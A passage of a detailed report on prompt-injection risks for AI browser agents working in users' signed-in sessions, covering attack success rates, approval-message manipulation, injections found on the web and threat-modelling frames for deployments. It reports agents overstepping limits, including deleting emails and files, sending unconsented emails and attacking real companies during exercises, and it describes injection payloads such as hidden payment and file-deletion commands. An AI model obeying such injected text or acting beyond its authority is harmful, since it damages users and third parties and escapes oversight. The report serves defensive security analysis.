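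The Gray Swan figures are 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The two cards used nearly the same number of attacks, and Claude did better even without its injection safeguards. But the figures are not directly comparable, because some of the attacks had been tailored to models that took part in the competitions, which puts those models at a disadvantage, and Anthropic reports only on models that did not take part. The benchmark also changes. The Decoder reported 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, and the September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after Gray Swan added to the test.

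Google's Parker says the company runs automated attacks on Chrome's agent and uses their success rate to check engineering changes, but doesn't publish the rate. Anthropic's card reports a 9.2% attack success rate against Gemini 3.7 Flash on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts. That test didn't include Chrome's origin sets or critic, so it doesn't measure how well Chrome would protect a signed-in user.

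The September models are no longer the newest. Anthropic announced two newer models on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's newer system card, includes a section on prompt injection. A team that uses Fable 5.2 should start with that system card instead of assuming the September rates still apply.

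### From one attempt to many

A low success rate per attempt can still give an attacker a good chance of succeeding eventually. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the two undefended Claude rates and to 1%, the rate that PYMNTS reports for an earlier version of Claude's browser extension:

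| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 50.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.64% | 23.5% | 93.1% | Over 99.9% |

The 1% figure came from an attacker that tried and combined several known techniques. Anthropic used the same kind of attacker to compare the extension's original safeguards with improved ones, but those results are mostly of historical interest now that there are newer models.

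Real attempts are often not independent. With a success rate of 2.64% and ten attempts per scenario, the formula predicts at least one success in 23.5% of scenarios, or about 26 of the 110. Anthropic found successes in only ten, but in those ten the attacks worked in 29 of 100 attempts. The average therefore combines many scenarios in which every attempt failed with a few that were quite easy to attack. A company whose set-up resembled one of the ten would be at much greater risk than the average.

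Older results have the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a desktop test succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. If attempts were independent, 40 without safeguards would have made at least one success almost certain, so attacks seem to have failed in some scenarios however often the attacker tried.

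None of the 1,100 attempts against auto mode succeeded, but if they were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.27% at the 95% confidence level. If attempts within a scenario tended to succeed or fail together, the test would be closer to 110 independent trials, and the rate could be as high as 2.7%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

Attackers can also target many people at once. Anthropic points out that someone could send a malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that obeyed it. The expected number of successes is the number of inboxes multiplied by the average success rate, even if the outcomes aren't independent. At a 0.07% success rate, an email that reached 10,000 inboxes with similar agents would give the attacker about seven working sessions, though a given company might see only one suspicious message.

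### How people review approval requests

Developers partly rely on users to catch what other safeguards miss, and the Rule of Two requires supervision for an agent that has all three of the rule's properties. OpenAI tested how much its confirmation policy helps with tasks in realistic workplace applications, such as email and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. A comparable task for the office worker's agent might involve two customers with the same name.

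| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal. With GPT-6 Astra, it reduced unauthorised transactions but made little difference to data exfiltration. A payment is an obvious point to stop and ask, but an agent about to send the wrong file may not realise that anything needs approval, so the user never gets a chance to object. These results mainly concern whether the model asks at the right time, and they don't show how carefully real people would read its requests.

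An attacker can also interfere with the approval request itself. Irshad and colleagues describe an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which the attacker fills the approval message with harmless text, pushes the dangerous part out of view, or leads the agent to write a misleading summary. Even a user who reads every word on the screen could then approve a different action from the one they think they are approving.

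Their defence has the browser write the approval message itself and recheck the action just before carrying it out, so a page can't substitute a different action after the user has agreed. They tested this with five open-weight models and 24 scenarios, including ordinary tasks. Without the defence, attacks succeeded in 68% to 100% of cases, depending on the model (the paper's introduction puts the lower figure at 80%). With it, none succeeded. The agents completed 78% of the ordinary tasks, and the defence never wrongly blocked one.

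A program played the user in those tests, as in the SPIDES experiment, so the results don't show whether a busy office worker would refuse these attacks. For evidence about people, Irshad and colleagues cite older research on computer security warnings. It found that people tend to ignore warnings they have grown used to or don't understand, and that clear, specific and accurate warnings work better. Most of those warnings concerned something the person was doing. When an agent is doing the work, the approval message may be all the user sees of the action, so errors in it matter more.

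There is little direct evidence on how people review agents' requests, but the older research suggests that the office worker's errand is a difficult case for human review. Nearly every email comes from a genuine customer, so the worker would approve many correct phone numbers before reaching the false one. Asking for approval less often might keep the worker more attentive, but then the harness needs a way to select which changes can go through without it. Chrome's fixed list of banking and medical sites presumably wouldn't include the company's own customer database, and a model might not classify a new phone number as consequential.

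Having the user complete the final step, as Chrome sometimes does with payments, avoids some of these problems. The user works on the real payment page and doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary. But the agent may already have filled in the amount and recipient, so the user still has to check them before paying.

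## Attacks and errors observed in real use

Public websites already contain injected instructions, and agents have deleted people's emails and files against their wishes. It is much harder to find a confirmed case in which an outsider steered an agent in a signed-in browser and the user lost money or data. As of early December 2026, the public record consists mostly of attempted attacks, researchers' demonstrations and agents' own mistakes.

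### Searches of the public web

In *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), Unit 42 described injected instructions that its parent company's security systems had detected on live websites. It published 12 examples and the share of injections with each aim. For *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google looked for familiar injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. Neither company published a total, so it isn't possible to tell from their reports how common injections are.

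In the academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. Many were tutorials or articles about prompt injection. The rest were 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two services that scan internet servers supplied another 3,312.

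| | Unit 42 | Google | Khodayari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material searched | The company's own telemetry, size not given | Common Crawl snapshots | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus two scanning services |
| Injections found | Not given | Not given | 15,387 |
| Harmful aims | About 38% rated high or critical | No share given; up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 | 58% disruption, 10% manipulating reputations, 0.1% data theft |
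| Deployed agent shown to obey | None | None | None |

The 38% combines four of Unit 42's categories: destroying data (14.2%), getting past AI content moderation (9.5%), pushing malicious sites up search rankings (8.1%) and unauthorised transactions (6.2%). Unit 42's chart shows 5.5% for moderation, but the chart's slices add up to only 95.5%, so the 9.5% in the text is probably right.

Unit 42 rated the severity of malicious instructions by what would happen if an agent obeyed them, not by how likely it was to obey. One page rated critical contained a command to erase the reader's files, apparently to punish AI systems for copying the site. For payments, one page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained instructions to start a paid subscription through a Google login. An agent with no accounts could not complete either transaction, but an agent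 in a browser already signed in to PayPal or Google might.

Unit 42's most elaborate example was a scam advertisement with 24 prompt injections, all meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed AI reviewer.

Google mostly found pranks, requests to AI summarisers, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and the one it published was a site owner's experiment. It also found file-deletion commands, which it thought were unlikely to work. Without a starting figure, the 32% rise in malicious injections could mean a few dozen more pages or many thousands.

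In the academic study, only 13 injections were meant to steal data, and nine of those targeted the model's standing instructions rather than user data. Website operators had written 78% of the injections, on their own sites. Comments and other user posts accounted for 1.4%, although they most resemble the attack through the office worker's inbox, in which the attacker writes into a site that someone else runs. About half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Agents that work from screenshots or the DOM normally don't receive these headers.

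These searches could easily have missed the more serious attacks. Google and Khodayari's team both started from known phrases, mostly commands to disregard a model's instructions, so they would tend to miss text written as helpful guidance for the task. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login, so it contains no inboxes, customer databases or private messages. The searches are therefore decent evidence about what an agent encounters on public pages, but almost no evidence about malicious email.

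### Whether agents obey what is out there

Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on real prompt injections in 5,200 trials. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. The models only had to summarise pages, so the trials don't show whether an agent would click or pay if an injection told it to.

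In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler reports finding a site that posed as documentation for a programming library. Its hidden text presents a $3 payment as a routine step in getting the software to work. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay without a spending limit, then tested it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had its own payment tool, so the test didn't involve anyone's signed-in browser.

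Zscaler also checked the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet. It had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the site requests. The site also takes cards, so the check can't rule out victims who paid that way. Zscaler linked the scam to ten similar sites, including a running-shoe site that Unit 42 had listed in March. The two companies were therefore partly describing the same campaign, and adding their findings together would count some of it twice.

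Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers similar payloads collected by the security company Forcepoint, including some meant to commit fraud or steal access keys. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani told the magazine that "a browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk" and that the impact grows with the agent's privileges.

### What incident databases count

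The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. AI software writes the monitor's summaries and the explanations of its classifications, and the OECD warns that neither represents its official views. Using the number of entries as a count of victims would be badly misleading.

In August 2026 the OECD's incident monitor added *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches*, which covers Zenity's PleaseFix presentation. The entry classes the harm as "realized" because a hijacked agent sent WhatsApp messages, but the agent sent them during a researchers' demonstration. The monitor also lists *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) as an incident, "even though no exploitation was confirmed". According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw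 That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025), researchers at the security company Radware had sent the malicious email to themselves.

The OECD's entry on the scam Zscaler reported, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), attributes financial losses to it, but Zscaler's own post doesn't show any. Academic papers can also blur the distinction between demonstrated attacks and actual harm. Iqbal describes attacks on agents as "already manifesting in practice", but most of the supporting examples are researchers' demonstrations.

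OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an attacker posted a Morse code message on X that led two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. The agents controlled a linked wallet, so the attacker needed no browser or cookies. As in attacks on browser agents, an outsider's text reached an agent that had someone else's authority to move money. The case is good evidence that attackers will use prompt injection when the reward is large and immediate. It may be well documented because cryptocurrency transfers are public, whereas a payment from an office worker's account would appear only in private records.

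### Agents that exceed their task

Harm without an attacker is easier to document. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that she told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. The agent had done this for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the agent condensed its working memory. It began deleting emails, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it had deleted hundreds of emails.

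For the office worker's company, the case shows the risk of relying on a confirmation rule that exists only in the model's instructions, because the model can lose that rule during a long task even without an attack. A harness that blocked any deletion without approval would still have worked. The company would also need a way for the worker to stop the agent from any location.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a Claude agent that deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) describes a personal assistant in private testing that sent emails without consent and kept reading inboxes after users had revoked its access. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*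 (2026) reports a user's unconfirmed claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from their Gmail account. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells data security and the cases cover many kinds of company systems.

These cases can't be used to calculate how often attacks and errors occur, because nobody knows how many tasks agents complete without trouble. SmarterArticles cites an October 2026 experiment by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs, but that figure doesn't measure ordinary use.

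In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. These are the most thoroughly investigated cases, but none involved a user's browser session or an outside attacker. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

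Anthropic found that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. The incidents are therefore only indirect evidence about office tasks. Still, Opus 4.7's assumption about a shared name resembles an agent confusing two customers, and in both cases the agent has enough access to act on its assumption before anyone checks it.

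### Tracing an action afterwards

Suppose a customer complains in June that the office worker's company has been texting a stranger. The database shows that the worker's account changed the phone number in March. The worker may have mistyped it, the agent may have picked the wrong record, or an attacker's email may have told the agent what to enter. The log entry would be the same in all three cases, and Iqbal notes that browsers' safeguards also assume the user performs each action.

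An investigator could tell these explanations apart only with the original email and the harness's record of what the agent read and did, which the company or the vendor may not have kept. Repeating the task wouldn't show which one is right, because a model's behavior varies from run to run and the vendor may have replaced this model since March.

Investigators can misread what an agent did even when they have a complete record. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, also missed an incident from January, which Anthropic found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Few companies that use a browser agent could search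 nearly that many.

Victims may have no reason to look for an attack. In the Deep Research demonstration, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own defences had nothing to detect, as Malwarebytes points out. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the scammers chose payments of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Users are also less likely to notice an agent forwarding a customer list than one deleting an inbox. Public reports therefore probably overrepresent conspicuous errors, and the lack of confirmed attacks on signed-in browsers is weak evidence that none have happened.

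### Why attackers may not have bothered

The other explanation is that attackers still have easier ways to get what they want. A phishing email can work on anyone with an inbox, but an injected instruction works only if the recipient uses an agent, the agent reads the message, and the browser has a session worth using. If only one recipient in 50 used an agent, the attacker would need to send 50 times as many emails to compromise the same number of sessions.

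Google similarly says that attackers consider whether an attack is worthwhile, that they used to see prompt injection as exotic and difficult, and that the AI systems they compromised often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. Security vendors' publications give this explanation some support. Zscaler, Forcepoint and Unit 42's parent company sell protection against these attacks and would benefit greatly from publicising a confirmed victim, but they have published attempts and sandbox tests instead. This suggests that victims are rare, or at least very hard to identify.

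Both explanations can be true, and the cost argument may not hold for long. Google expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and attackers automate their own work. Its latest snapshot was from February, seven months before OpenAI launched dots. Attackers can also combine old and new methods, as in the $3 scam. The site shows human visitors the same payment options, so the hidden text for agents was a small addition to an ordinary fraud.

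## Choosing a frame for a deployment

None of the published frames comes with instructions for choosing it over the others, but a security team can compare what each frame's creators say it covers with government advice on which facts about an agent matter most. The choice still takes judgement, because the published experiments test agents and defences, not whether teams find more problems when they start from one frame rather than another.

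### Facts to establish first

The sessions an agent inherits largely determine how much harm it can do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on August 20, 2026, and is preparing formal guidance to replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC counts authenticated sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", or what it could damage if it malfunctions or an attacker takes it over. The NCSC also asks organisations to consider services the agent can reach indirectly. For the office worker, these include any account whose password-reset messages arrive in the inbox.

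The team also needs to know who can write what the agent reads. Anyone with an email address can write to the inbox. Sometimes an attacker can even get text into the channel that carries the user's own requests. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) describes ShadowPrompt, a pair of flaws that let any website send Claude in Chrome a prompt as though the user had typed it. The extension trusted every subdomain of claude.ai, and one of them hosted a third-party CAPTCHA with a flaw that let outsiders run a script there. A later version fixed the problem. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents, but the example is still useful because a team that listed only emails and web pages as sources of untrusted text would have missed this attack.

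Some actions are much harder to undo than others. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the UK, the US, Canada and New Zealand recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Payments and inbox deletions are obvious candidates for extra protection. A false phone number is easy to correct, but if nobody notices it for three months, the correction won't recall the texts that the company has already sent to a stranger.

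The protections a team can add itself depend on whether it controls the browser and the websites. The office worker's company can change its own database but not its webmail provider's pages, and it depends on the browser vendor for what the agent can do. According to Borah, the Claude extension's debugging tools include one that reads network requests and can expose session identifiers. An attacker who obtained an identifier might be able to use the session from another computer, even after the team stopped the agent.

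Finally, the team has to establish whether a person is watching the agent. Turner reports that the NCSC distinguishes agents whose actions people approve in advance, agents that people monitor and can interrupt, and agents that work without human review. A product can move between these settings as its user loses patience. Borah warns that people who see too many prompts switch to a permissive mode, and mentions a test in which an agent got approval for a plan and then visited a website that wasn't in it. The six agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval, a standard that OpenAI's confirmation policy doesn't meet.

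### A page summariser that cannot act

Suppose the office worker uses only a sidebar that summarises the open email. The lethal trifecta is a good frame to start with because it fits this case closely and takes a few minutes to apply. The sidebar receives private data and untrusted text, so the team has to confirm that it cannot send anything out. There is some direct evidence that this kind of limit works. Firefox's AI Mode was both the least risky and the least capable of the seven products in the University of Washington tests.

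A team that stopped there would overlook false answers, such as a summary that repeats an attacker's bank account number. Neither the trifecta nor Meta's rule covers these. The team might also be wrong that no data can leave, for instance if the sidebar loads images in its answers. The email's text normally goes to the vendor's servers for processing, which some companies would count as a breach by itself.

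Trail of Bits' trust zones cover these gaps because they include the vendor's servers and count untrusted text as a violation even if no data leaves. The team can trace the email from the inbox to the sidebar, the vendor and the worker's screen, and check whether data could leak at each step. For a summariser, this is probably worth the trouble in a payments department but not for someone reading newsletters.

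### A research agent in a clean browser

An agent that compares suppliers' prices on public websites needs to read pages from strangers and fill in forms, but it doesn't need access to anyone's accounts. Meta's Rule of Two suits it well, since the research assistant in Meta's example uses a browser with no saved sessions. This protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists an attack, because the browser has no session for the agent to use.

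The main task is to make sure that the agent has no access to anything sensitive. The user may attach a confidential price list to the request, and a browser inside the office network may reach devices that trust any machine on it. The NCSC advises blocking network access by default and permitting only necessary connections, but a company can't predict which websites a research agent will need. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests a proxy that requires manual approval for communications outside agreed boundaries when an agent needs internet access and a list of permitted sites can't provide enough control. The highest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction allows no external access, which would rule out web research. A company would need a less restrictive setup, such as one that allows open access to the web but none to internal addresses.

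The Rule of Two helps little with harm that needs no private data. For example, a supplier's page might trick the agent into downloading malware or entering a competition, or show it a false price. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is a sensible second frame because it covers deceptive pages and malicious websites. Its entries for both are based on realistic tests, which is stronger evidence than most threat-list entries have.

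The team also has to notice when the deployment changes. If a supplier shows trade prices only to registered customers, someone will sooner or later sign the agent in. The agent then has an authenticated session, and the company faces most of the same problems as in the office worker's case.

### The office worker's errand

The Rule of Two quickly shows that the office worker's agent needs supervision, but it gives the same answer for every agent in a user's own browser. Asking whose authority each action uses is more informative here because it helps identify the false phone number, the attack that is easiest to miss with the other frames.

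David C, a technical director at the NCSC, offers a simple way to apply this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. The post endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

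If the rule is applied literally, the agent can't finish the task. The company's customers have no access to its database, so the agent would lose its own access when it read the first email. The rule could be applied more loosely by considering what the company would let this customer do unaided. The company would presumably let customers change only their own phone numbers, which is a reason to check that the record matches the sender's verified address. With that check, the worker wouldn't have to spot a mismatch in an approval box.

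This frame assesses each action separately, so it can miss a leak. Suppose the agent replies to a customer to confirm a change and includes part of another customer's record. The agent was right to reply and chose the correct recipient, but the message should not have contained that record. Information-flow control can catch this leak because it tracks the data into the message and checks who may read it. Laboratory results support using software for such checks, at least when the labels are correct. Putting authority first is a judgement about which harm matters most to this company. A hospital has more to fear from a leak than from a wrong phone number, so it could reasonably put information flow first.

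Borah recommends keeping email out of agents' browser profiles. This errand requires email, but the company could have customers send contact changes to a separate mailbox that receives no password resets. It could also do without the agent. The six agencies advise organisations to consider the full range of ways to handle a repetitive task, including dropping it. If customers could sign in and update their own phone numbers, their logins would identify which records to change, and nobody would need to read the emails.

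### An agent with administrator rights

Many companies will encounter agents in software they already use. Slack, Zoom, Google Workspace and Salesforce had all built agents into their products by the end of 2025, according to *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025), an opinion piece in Security Boulevard. Such an agent may have its own account with broad permissions and serve hundreds of employees.

The narrower meaning of "confused deputy", which compares the agent's rights with those of the person asking, is the natural starting point here. The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Checking the employee's permissions would have prevented the agent from deleting the logs.

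The timing of the check matters too. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker later compromises a scheduling component, and the agent still uses its old permissions to run account functions that should need a fresh check each time.

Comparing rights wouldn't reveal how the attacker got into the scheduling component. It also wouldn't help much with the agencies' procurement agent, whose outputs other agents come to trust without checking. An attacker who compromises one minor tool gains the procurement agent's access and can change contracts and approve payments. OWASP's agentic list is a suitable second frame because it covers the supply chain, communication between agents and failures that spread. For a system with many agents, a team might prefer the more detailed MAESTRO.

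The agencies recommend OWASP's work and ATLAS for threat modelling, but they warn that existing lists, including ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language-model applications, may not capture attacks unique to agents. The warning applies less to OWASP's agentic list, which the agencies include among their further resources.

The agencies' scenarios are all hypothetical, so the case for this pairing is mostly conceptual. It is still one of the easier choices to defend, because programmers have understood this kind of confused deputy since the 1980s and checking the user's rights doesn't require predicting how a model will behave.

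### A desktop agent with files and a terminal

On a desktop, the harness often can't tell where text came from, and a single typed command can do a lot. So treating the agent as a fallible insider is a better starting point than tracking data between websites. This choice is based partly on real incidents in which agents deleted files and emails that their users wanted to keep.

The NCSC's interim advice fits this view. It recommends always running agents in a sandbox, which restricts the machines, files and networks they can reach. Turner reports that the NCSC also recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration, because an agent might find a weakness in the sandbox. An agent can also lose an instruction during a long task, as Summer Yue's seems to have done, so the NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions but warns against relying on instructions alone.

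An agent with a terminal may also be able to delete the evidence of what it did. The agencies recommend that it have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. Ending the agent's process may not be enough to stop it, so the NCSC wants operators to be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model.

Treating the agent as an insider doesn't help a team trace how an instruction moved from an email into a file and then into a command. Information-flow control, as in Flowsh, can trace this for shell commands but not for the agent's clicks. For clicks, the team has to rely on the sandbox and keep the customer list off the agent's machine.

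The six agencies also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method for finding harm that arises from interactions between parts, even when no part fails. It seems well suited to desktop agents, but the agencies give no worked example, so a team using it would have to do much of the adaptation itself.

The five cases compare as follows:

| Deployment | Start from | What a team could overlook | Second frame | Main support for the choice |
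|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page summariser that cannot act | Lethal trifecta | False answers, and data leaving through images or the vendor | Trail of Bits' trust zones | Outside tests of what assistants can reach |
| Research agent in a clean browser | Rule of Two | Deceptive pages and malicious downloads | MITRE ATLAS | Meta's own example and demonstrated attacks |
| Office worker's errand | Whose authority each action uses | Private data inside a permitted message | Information-flow control | Laboratory tests of the checks, and judgement for the order |
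| Agent with administrator rights | The agent's rights compared with the user's | Compromised tools and agents that trust each other | OWASP's agentic list | Conceptual analysis and hypothetical scenarios |
| Desktop agent with files and a terminal | The agent as an insider | The path of an instruction or file | Information-flow control for shell commands | Documented mistakes, and judgement for the second frame |

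### The website operator's view

A website's operator may have agents using the site whether it wants them or not. It sees only a valid session, and, as Borah points out, no unusual login raises an alarm. The operator can't choose the agent's model, put the agent in a sandbox or count its abilities, so most of the frames are of little use to it, apart from the question of authority.

An agent acting for one customer can harm another who has no say in how it works. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfill its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

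An operator can guard against part of this by checking, for every request, whether the signed-in account is allowed to change that particular entry. This check doesn't require knowing whether a person or an agent sent the request. The operator can also keep removed entries for a while so that staff can restore them. These are ordinary precautions, but they matter more with agents, which may try options that most customers would never think of.

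Checking the account's rights doesn't protect the office worker's customer database, because the worker may edit every record. The operator would also have to know what the worker asked for. Hossen's experiment is the best evidence that a list of approvals held by the service can work, but few websites can receive one. Borah recommends the simpler measure of asking users to prove their identity again before sensitive actions. That would at least interrupt an agent about to approve an outside application, though the user could still confirm the wrong thing.

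Operators would also benefit if agents identified themselves. Turner reports that the NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for others to attribute, for instance by using internet addresses that can be looked up or adding identifying information to outgoing messages. An agent in a vendor's cloud could do this fairly easily. One in the office worker's own browser normally shares the worker's internet address, so the address won't distinguish the agent from the worker. Operators also can't treat a missing label as proof that a person is there.

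### What NIST and the NCSC offer so far

Neither agency has published a finished threat model for agents in signed-in browsers. NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed uses, but its draft outline is for predictive AI. A team that wants an official checklist for its browser agent will have to wait or adapt the general controls.

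On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that focuses on agents, with comments open until December 18. It classifies attacks by several criteria, including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which could help a team describe its attacker more precisely. Like the other lists, though, it can't show which sessions a particular browser holds.

NIST's most directly usable work may be its advice on testing, which a team can follow whichever frame it chooses. After initial experiments on agent hijacking, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation concluded that tests should adapt to each system, that results for individual tasks can be more informative than an average, and that repeated attempts may give more realistic results. The office worker's company would therefore test the false phone number separately from the stolen customer list, and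 try each attack many times with different wording.

The NCSC gives more practical advice on deployment, though it wrote the August guidance mainly for organisations building environments where agents have a lot of autonomy. A company that simply switches on a browser extension may have no sandbox to configure, so the NCSC's May advice may be more useful to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the agency's position that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain it.

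### Whether to deploy at all

Some experts think it is too early to choose a frame for the office worker's errand because companies should not run it yet. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington's news service that "browser agents aren't ready for the public" and that even careful users shouldn't trust them in a browser that holds their credentials. This advice does not rule out a research agent in a clean browser.

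The technology advisory firm Gartner went further in December 2025 and told its clients to block AI browsers for now. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists its reasons, including prompt injection, stolen credentials, company data going to AI providers and agents booking the wrong flights. Gartner also worried that employees would have the browser complete their security training for them. It expected mistakes to remain a concern and thought cautious organisations might need to keep the block for longer. Thurrott's *Gartner* reports that the firm's definition of an AI browser includes a sidebar that summarises pages, so a company that applied the advice broadly might also block that feature.

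Gartner's advice is now a year old, and OpenAI has since retired Atlas, one of the browsers that prompted it. But in August 2026 Zenity demonstrated attacks that reached users' accounts through several current products, so prompt injection is still a concern. The stronger objections to a ban are practical. Javvad Malik of the security-training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last and that companies should assess each AI service instead. Security Boulevard points out that a browser ban misses the agents inside office software. That is a reason to examine those agents too, but it doesn't justify giving another agent access to the inbox.

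Google and Meta both have products to promote and would allow agents within limits, but their published advice is fairly strict. Google tells developers that they can't guarantee safety inside the model, and recommends fixed limits on which sites an agent may use, along with confirmation from the user. Meta's rule would let the office worker's agent run only under supervision or another reliable check. In Meta's email example, the agent may send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Perplexity's submission to NIST, similarly recommends layers of defence and fixed rules for high-consequence actions.

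Trail of Bits and SPIDES both call for restoring a firm boundary in browsers, but they differ on whether to build it from origins or from labels on data. A company can't do much of this alone, because it needs browser vendors and, for labels, website operators to take part. In the meantime, Trail of Bits recommends an isolated browser without the user's cookies, which is close to Kohlbrenner's advice.

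The disagreement is therefore about whether to allow agents that need the user's accounts. Supporters rely heavily on human approval, but there is little direct evidence about how well people review agents' requests. Opponents can point to many successful demonstrations of attacks but hardly any confirmed victims, so they can't show how much harm a ban would prevent. A company has to decide mainly on how much it could lose. David C accepts that language models may be a poor choice for some systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

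The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The office worker's errand probably doesn't qualify, because the agent reads private correspondence and changes customer records. A company that went ahead anyway could follow the agencies' advice to increase an agent's access in stages. For the first few weeks, the agent might only list the changes it would make while the worker entered them by hand. The company could then count how often the agent chose the wrong record. Those weeks might not include any malicious emails, so the team would still have to send some to test the agent.
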